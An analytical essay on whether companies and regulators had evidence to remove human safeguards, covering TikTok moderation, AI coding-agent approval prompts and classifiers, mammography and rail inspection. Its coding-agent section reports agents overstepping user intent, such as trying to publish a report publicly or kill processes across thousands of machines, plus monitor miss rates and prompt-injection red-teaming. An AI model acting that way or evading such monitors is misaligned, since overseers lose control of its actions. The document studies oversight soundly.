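TikTok cut moderators in Berlin and then, in August 2025, put more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London at risk. It planned to concentrate the work in fewer places and use more AI. Moderators in Berlin went on strike, and in Britain the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and online safety campaigners asked Parliament to investigate. The TUC said that TikTok was replacing skilled staff with "unproven" AI and poorly paid workers abroad. According to Radio Royal, Sky News also understood that agency workers in other countries would take over some of the jobs. So TikTok was partly replacing human reviewers with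 other human reviewers, who might catch more or less.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether TikTok had assessed the risk to users. TikTok replied on 7 November that its evidence suggested the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. It shared neither the data nor a risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the company had "come up empty" and called on the government and Ofcom, the regulator for online safety, to do more. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risks before making a significant change to its service, so TikTok should have had an assessment if these cuts count as a significant change.

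TikTok answered that it had found over 99% of the violating videos it removed before anyone reported them. That percentage is a poor measure of how many harmful videos it missed. If users post 1,000 harmful videos and TikTok finds 500 itself and removes 5 more after reports, it has found 99% of the videos it removed, but 495 are still online. The percentage would rise if users stopped reporting videos.

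In a letter to the committee, TikTok (2026) later gave a fuller comparison:

| | October–December 2024 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153 million | 175 million |
| Removed videos as a share of uploads | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched | 80.1% | 93% |

Removing more videos before anyone sees them is an improvement, but the share of uploads that TikTok removed fell by more than a quarter. A smaller share of uploads may have been harmful, or TikTok may have missed more of the harmful ones. An estimate of the prevalence of harmful videos would help to distinguish the two. The figures are also global, so they don't show the effect of cuts in London or Berlin separately.

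### What Europe's data can and can't show

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish, for each official EU language, indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and the number of moderators who work in that language. Platforms must also send the European Commission a record of each decision to restrict a post, stating whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision.

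The public database of these decisions is unreliable. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million records from the database's first 100 days with reports from eight social media platforms and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. The database also covers only posts that a platform acted on, so a harmful post that the software missed would have no entry.

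The accuracy figures also need careful reading, because the Act does not define accuracy. If a platform counts every removal as correct unless someone appeals and wins, its accuracy will look very high. By that method, YouTube's removals in its worst quarter of 2020 were 98.6% accurate, although half of the appeals succeeded. Meta's precision figure is a much better measure, because its staff label a sample of removed posts whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. But they all follow Meta's instructions, and the sample leaves out rule-breaking posts that Meta failed to remove.

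Outsiders can look for posts that moderators missed. Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's hate speech rules, and moderators removed about half, according to Gizmodo. Moderators may have left some posts up because they interpreted the rules differently, and the test measured Facebook's response to reports rather than its ability to find posts without them. A similar test before and after a cut in reviewers would still reveal any large change in how a platform responds to reports.

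Differences between languages are a strong reason to distrust a single global figure. If 98% of a platform's removals are in languages where its precision is 92%, and the other 2% are in a language where half the removals are wrong, overall precision is still 91%. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta says the new ones cover the languages of 98% of people online, but covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content during the 2021 Israeli-Palestinian conflict. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

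The Act also bars platforms from deciding users' complaints about removals by automated means alone, and requires qualified staff to supervise those decisions. This prevents a repeat of Instagram's quarter without appeals, provided people can use the process. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals did not let users properly explain their case or supply evidence. If that is right, some wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram stand even after an appeal, and any accuracy figure based on appeals includes them as correct decisions.

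## On what evidence did AI companies stop asking users to approve each action?

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, stopped asking most users of its coding agent to approve each action unless they chose to keep the prompts. A week earlier it had published an estimate that a typical user catches about one in seven dangerous actions. TikTok and Meta had published nothing as direct about their moderators. The estimate is good evidence that the approval prompt gave the average user very little protection. It is weaker evidence about careful users, and it covers only coding.

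### The prompt and its decline

A *coding agent* is a language model that can act on a computer. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, changes them, runs commands and checks the results until the task seems finished. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve most edits and commands before it carried them out. This conservative mode made the user a human backup.

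Approving an agent's commands is harder than deciding whether an app may use a phone's camera. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the agent picks its commands as it works, so the developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task.

Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may have read the prompts before accepting them, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when asked about the work as a whole.

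Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a standing permission for commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

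OpenAI saw the same habit among internal users of its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when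 something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they catch many dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. An interruption can also come too late to stop an irreversible action. Such actions are rare, about 0.8% of those Anthropic sampled from other companies' use of its models, but asking first is most useful for them.

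*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that most were very concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but that greater concern did not consistently go with more careful approval. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action. The true figures could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit to this in a survey.

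For a large share of sessions, then, Anthropic was not replacing an attentive reviewer. It was replacing a quick click, or nothing.

### A second model takes over

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, an option in which a classifier approves or blocks each risky action. On 7 August the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. Users who had set a different default kept it. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan in current versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the VS Code editor. Manual approval is an unusually easy safeguard to restore, because users can return to it at any time with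 a keyboard shortcut.

In outline, auto mode works like this:

1. Reading and searching go ahead without review because they change nothing. So do edits to files inside the project, since developers keep earlier versions and can go back to them.
2. Most other actions go to the classifier, which is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something.
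3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it then reasons through the case before deciding.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate check scans web pages and other incoming material for *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker has hidden there to take control of the agent.

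Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. This resembles the hard limits on trading desks, except that a trading limit compares two numbers, while here a language model first has to recognise what the action is.

Anthropic stands to gain from fewer approval prompts, because an agent that can run for hours is a more valuable product than one that stops every few minutes. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the keenest teams adopted it first. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic blog post (Vorwerck, 2026), adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

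### The first tests

Anthropic based the March launch on three tests, which it describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside. In the hardest test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. The 17% represents about nine cases, so sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

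Anthropic could have missed fewer dangerous actions by using only the quick first stage, which missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms about twentyfold but let more than twice as many dangerous actions through. The tradeoff is defensible if frequent false alarms would lead people to turn the checks off, as the standing permissions suggest they would.

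In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic knew about the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action or because someone or something flagged it afterwards, so the set is not a random sample of dangerous actions and leaves out any harm that went unnoticed. The refusals show that some of Anthropic's own engineers were reading their prompts and stopping bad actions.

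Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It recommended the mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the approval prompts. The evidence was good enough to offer those people an optional feature, but making it everyone's default required knowing how much the prompts protected other users.

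### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands by planting errors, one of the two ways to measure a backup's catch rate without removing it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing harmful could run. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

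The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
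| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. With so few catches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If Anthropic had kept both safeguards, 110 dangerous commands would have got through, compared with 116 (about 5% more) with the classifier alone and 910 with the testers alone.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these at the same rate as the others. The commands they refused were therefore mostly ones the classifier also caught, and their overall catch rate, though low, overstated how much they added.

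The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the research on automation complacency. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they approved dangerous commands, because they were already approving about 83% of them early on. They may have developed a habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands.

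The 13.6% may be too low, because the testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment. People who might lose their own company's database would probably read more closely. But they would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, so the classifier probably still catches more than average users do.

The marginal catch rate depends more on who is reviewing. An engineer who knows the system well might catch 70% of dangerous commands, including half of those the classifier misses. The classifier alone would still do better than the engineer alone, but removing the engineer from the pair would double the number of dangerous commands that got through. The study does not rule out such engineers, because Anthropic published only averages across testers and by session length.

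Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only twenty, the classifier's 89% would be much less certain than 1,053 trials suggest, because many people would have been tested on the same few dangers. And a clearly dangerous command is easier to classify than the cases from March, where the difficulty was usually determining whether the user had consented.

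Removing the prompts also changes how much work people give the agent. If we take the study's figures at face value, harm per dangerous action falls nearly eightfold, from 910 to 116. If agents then do 25% more work, total harm is still 84% lower. But if people run so many agents that the number of dangerous actions rises eightfold, total harm is no lower than before.

### Fewer harmful sessions?

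Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

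This is the only published comparison from real work, and it agrees with the study, but it is weak evidence on its own. Suppose Claude Code runs 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the two modes are equally safe, with serious harm in 63 sessions each. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm are exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. That could happen if, for instance, a blocked action made a flag more likely. Publishing the number of harmful sessions per thousand, flagged or not, would have avoided this problem.

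Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in skill or in the tasks they do. If the grader makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will miss harm that the classifier let through but catch harm that a person let through, which favours auto mode. Meta has the same problem when it uses AI both to remove posts and to estimate how many it missed. Sessions in auto mode probably involve more actions, and so more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

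Anthropic gives examples from inside the company. In one, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. The classifier stopped both. These examples show that dangerous actions occur in ordinary work, but not how many the classifier missed.

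Gusto, a business software company, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier works, but the rate alone doesn't show that the blocks were justified, though they may well have been. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Zero successes in 720 attacks

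Accidents and attacks need different evidence, because attackers look for whatever the classifier misses. Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Keeping some attacks back was good practice, because the results show that the classifier had not just learned the examples.

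Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of its 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. The 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and an attack that fails once against a given model will usually fail again. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate for new scenarios is therefore closer to 3/72, or about 4%, than to the 0.4% that 720 independent trials would give. This assumes that future attacks will resemble the 72 scenarios. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

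The result also owes more to the models than to auto mode. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded. If each of the three models faced all 720 attacks, that is about two successes in 2,160, leaving almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. In Codex, the automatic reviewer had more attacks to stop. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on. Anthropic paid for this comparison with its competitor and noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of the reviewer.

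In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He worries more about prompt injection, and wants independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved it. He describes a possible attack, through a malicious software package, that he isn't sure any version of auto mode could stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on a classifier being right. This approach is safer where it is practical, but many useful tasks need that access.

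### Ambiguous requests and high stakes

The lowest catch rate comes from an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 routine maintenance requests that left some doubt about what the user had authorised. In one, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. Claude attempted 142 actions that went beyond the requests, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a false-negative rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

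Ji and colleagues stress that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the spring version, before Anthropic made its later improvements. Still, the published miss rates vary so much that no single one can stand for the whole:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
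| Real cases at Anthropic, March | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues), April | 142 | 81% |
| Commands shown to paid testers, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks after the improvements, August | Not published | 7% |

How often auto mode fails depends on the cases it handles. A developer who gives exact instructions in a private project will have few cases like those of Ji and colleagues, while someone who types "tidy up the old jobs" on a shared system may have many. Nobody has tested people on the same ambiguous requests. They might do no better than the paid testers, but the person who typed the request knows which jobs they meant.

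Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. That advice is right, and some users follow it. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who checks each action by hand when working on live systems. At Nuro, the robotaxi developer, an engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Anthropic chose these success stories, so they don't show how common such care is. A default matters most to people who never change their settings, and they may be the least likely to notice when a task has become high-stakes.

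Anthropic has published less evidence for its October extension of auto mode to other apps. It says that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code, and that it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But people use the other apps for different work, and many of these users are not programmers. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back an email once someone has read it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic may have run good tests on the other apps, but from what it has published, it appears to have moved into a new operating domain based on results from the old one, as Waymo did when it moved onto freeways.

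### Codex keeps the fence

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, as a third option between manual approval and full access. By default, Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit the project's files but cannot use the network, and it needs permission only to act outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its limits stay the same, and the only change is that a second agent reviews these requests instead of the user.

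Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 actions that needed review.

OpenAI's evidence on safety is thinner than Anthropic's. Its reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack and 90.2% across all categories, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This measures convenience, since agreeing with users is no sign of good judgement if they approve nearly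 everything. OpenAI did not publish how often users caught such problems, so outsiders cannot calculate how much their approval added to safety.

The design partly compensates for the reviewer's mistakes, which matter only for the 7% or so of actions that leave the sandbox. Fixed limits hold for the rest. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but in March Anthropic described it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs setting up. OpenAI warns that its testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

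### Amazon's disputed return to sign-off

Amazon, by contrast, reportedly added a human approval requirement for AI-assisted code changes. In March 2026 its shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that the company blamed "a software code deployment" at the time. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, an internal briefing linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve such changes.

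Amazon disputes this, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says reports of new approval requirements are false. In February, it had rejected a Financial Times report that its AI coding tools had caused outages in its cloud business, according to GeekWire.

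The internal documents don't fully match the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and someone had deleted the reference to AI from the later one. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amazon could add checks on critical systems without requiring sign-off for all AI-assisted work.

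If Amazon did bring in such a rule, it has published no evidence of how many errors the senior engineers catch. Its account of the one AI-related incident gives reason to doubt that human review catches errors reliably, because a person was checking the AI's advice and followed it anyway. Senior engineers with more and more changes to approve could also end up approving them as quickly as Claude Code's users approved prompts. But a sign-off before deployment is more likely to work than a prompt before every command, because reviewers make one decision about a finished change instead of hundreds about single steps, and developers seem to read code more carefully than approval requests.

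## Has anyone tested the removal itself, and how do the cases compare?

Companies that remove a safeguard mostly publish evidence about the system that remains, which doesn't show how much harm the safeguard was still preventing. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, a dispute over track inspection, Judge Smith (2024) described the comparison that would show this. Railroads could use automated inspection either way, so the choice was between automation with the full schedule of human inspections and automation with fewer of them.

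There are five main ways to make this kind of comparison:

| Design | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases lose the safeguard | Breast screening in Sweden | Needs many cases and fairly common harm |
| Staged withdrawal | The safeguard shrinks in steps, each with a limit on a measured outcome | Track inspection, automatic landing | Other things change between steps |
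| Natural experiment | An outside event removes the safeguard | NYSE's floor and YouTube's reviewers in 2020 | The event has other effects too |
| Planted errors | Testers insert known errors and count how many the backup stops | The 1,053 coding testers | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| Silent running | The system judges real cases while people work as usual, without seeing its answers | Breast screening in Sweden | Errors that both miss stay hidden |

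A randomised trial gives the clearest answer because, apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the change being tested. Planted errors and silent running put nobody at extra risk, but they can miss changes in behaviour. For example, a radiologist who knows a colleague will read the same scan may look less closely than one who reads it alone.

### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), so each is a backup for the other. The MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. It randomly assigned women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.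 Half had the usual two readers and half had a new arrangement with AI.

In the AI group, software called Transpara first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the scans. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader. At that rate, 100 scans would need about 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The trial measured a reduction of 44.2%.

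The researchers had planned a safety check partway through the study, and a fall in detection would have been a reason to stop early. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The next table gives the final results, from The ASCO Post, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and epocrates. *Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer that screening correctly cleared.

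| | With AI, mostly one reader | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly compared the number of interval cancers, because these include the ones that screening missed. The rates work out to 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set in advance the largest increase they would accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*. The result passed, so at that confidence level the margin must have been at least 18%, or roughly 17 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women. The trial therefore rules out a large rise in missed cancers but doesn't prove a fall.

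The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other. Even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78%. Some of those extra cancers might safely have been found at the next screening, or might never have caused illness. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit.

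MASAI is the strongest test of a removal in any of these fields, but it added AI at the same time as it took away most second readings. It compared this arrangement with readings by two radiologists without AI, so it can't show how many cancers a second radiologist would have caught that the AI and the first radiologist both missed. That would have taken a third group, with AI and two radiologists for every scan.

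Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer because two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI could also send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). Every scan had three separate readings, so researchers can also use the records to count what the second radiologist added to the first radiologist and the AI.

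Some screening programmes were already using AI before the final MASAI results. In Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings and reading work fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in Germany. Neither programme assigned women at random to screening with AI.

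So far, the final results have led mainly to recommendations. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the trial's researchers think the findings could justify using AI in screening, especially where radiologists are scarce. The European panel also supports its use. A health service that agrees still has to decide whether the result applies to the software it buys. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026).

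### Fewer visual inspections of railway track

US railroads have tried withdrawing human track inspections in stages. Federal rules require inspectors to look over busy main lines twice a week. Railroads also use machines that measure *track geometry*, such as the distance between the rails, and the newest ones ride on trains and need no crew to operate them. These machines can detect a deviation of 0.04 inches, while an inspector with good hand tools is usually accurate to about an eighth of an inch, according to *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety.

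In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration let BNSF, a large freight railroad, reduce visual inspections on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. Its *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program To Evaluate Automated Track Inspection* (2018) sets out the planned steps. The last column gives the highest permitted rate of serious geometry defects without a protective measure, such as a lower speed limit.

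| Days | Visual inspections of main line | Machine inspections of main line | Permitted defects per 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Existing schedule | About weekly | 6.95 |
| 61–120 | Weekly | About weekly | 5.0 |
| 121–300 | Twice a month, plus targeted checks | At least twice a month | 4.8 |
| 301–365 | Twice a month, plus targeted checks | At least twice a month | 4.6 |

The track workers' union sued, arguing that only people can spot some defects. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division v. Department of Transportation* (2019), accepting the FRA's argument that testing a schedule with fewer human inspections required cutting some inspections.

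BNSF took 28 months instead of 12. It reported that manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles and the machines found 4.54, according to Judge Smith (2023) in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that the rate of geometry defects later fell by 63% on BNSF's route between Chicago and Los Angeles. These results are good reasons to add the machines but weak evidence for cutting human inspections, because BNSF did both and the machines could account for the whole improvement.

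The numerical limits in the test had a similar flaw, because they covered only geometry. Geometry machines can't directly detect poor drainage, bad crossties or faults in switches, so those problems could go unnoticed for longer while the measured defect rate stayed low. BNSF and the FRA did plan joint field inspections at the start and end of the test, which were a better check. Railroads may also have reasons not to look for a defect. Murphy (2026) quotes a BNSF executive who said the company was "nervous" about using the technology to find one type of defect, because the rules would force it to slow its trains.

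By November 2021, track geometry problems had caused no derailments on any railroad's test routes. But track problems of all kinds caused only 382 reportable derailments nationwide in 2020, so the absence of derailments on a few test routes is weak evidence of safety. Five other railroads ran similar programmes. One of them, CSX, never made fewer than two visual inspections a week, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023).

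In 2021 the FRA let BNSF continue with fewer inspections and add the Chicago–Los Angeles route. It refused a further expansion in 2022, and again in 2023 after the appeals court told it to explain its refusal. On 21 June 2024 the court ordered the FRA to expand the waiver. Smith held that BNSF had met the FRA's conditions and had to show only that fewer inspections were consistent with safety. Judge James Graves agreed that the FRA had justified its refusal badly but dissented from the order. He thought that meeting the conditions entitled BNSF to ask for more track but did not guarantee approval.

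In *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), published that October, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) still insisted that machines were no substitute for visual inspections. In December 2025, under a new administration, it let all railroads apply for a five-year waiver. The industry had asked to cut visual inspections to two a month, but the FRA allowed only a cut to one a week (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). A railroad must also run the machines monthly and keep geometry defects at or below 2 per 100 miles. If it exceeds that limit, it returns to the full inspection schedule from the next inspection week. This is an unusually strong way to restore a safeguard because nobody has to argue for it after the limit is exceeded.

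The FRA also ruled that a railroad cannot use its data to show that cutting inspections is safe unless it actually cuts them. Events near Altoona, Pennsylvania, illustrate why. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there on 2 August 2026, and trains derailed on 11 August and 23 October. But the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad had not reduced its visual inspections in the area, so the derailments don't show whether reducing them is safe, and a clean record wouldn't have either. The same article cites the union's claim that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. If that is right, it is a good reason to keep some human inspections, but it doesn't tell us how many.

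CSX planned to start reducing inspections on 1 July, according to a union release in the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). CSX's data may now become more useful.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the decisions with enough public evidence to rate. "Independent" means someone who did not stand to gain from the removal judged the evidence beforehand.

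| Case | Who decided | Thresholds fixed in advance | Removal tested | Comparison | Independent | Evidence on severe harm | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2020 | Company | Not public | Partly, by replay | Same car with its driver | No | No severe crashes in 6.2 million miles | Easy |
| Waymo, freeways, 2025 | Company, with permits | Not public | Not publicly | None published | No | Not public | Easy, done in 2026 |
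| Uber, second operator, 2017 | Company | No | No | None | No | None | Easy, done after a death |
| Cruise, 2021–23 | Company and state | Not public | Not publicly | Human drivers | Partly | Too few miles | Easy |
| Tesla, 2026 | Company | Not public | In stages, few results | None published | No | Too few miles | Easy |
| Automatic landing | Regulators | Yes | Yes, in stages | Pilots' accident rate | Yes | Calculated, too rare to count | Easy, per flight |
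| Flight engineer, 1981 | Regulator and task force | No | Partly, both crew sizes already flew | Three-person crews | Yes | About 15 years of accidents | Hard in new cockpits |
| Twin-engined flights | Regulator | Yes | Yes, in stages | Set shutdown rate | Yes | Estimated from single shutdowns | Easy |
| One pilot in cruise | Regulator refused | Equivalent safety, no figure | In simulators | Two pilots | Yes | Few simulated flights | Nothing removed |
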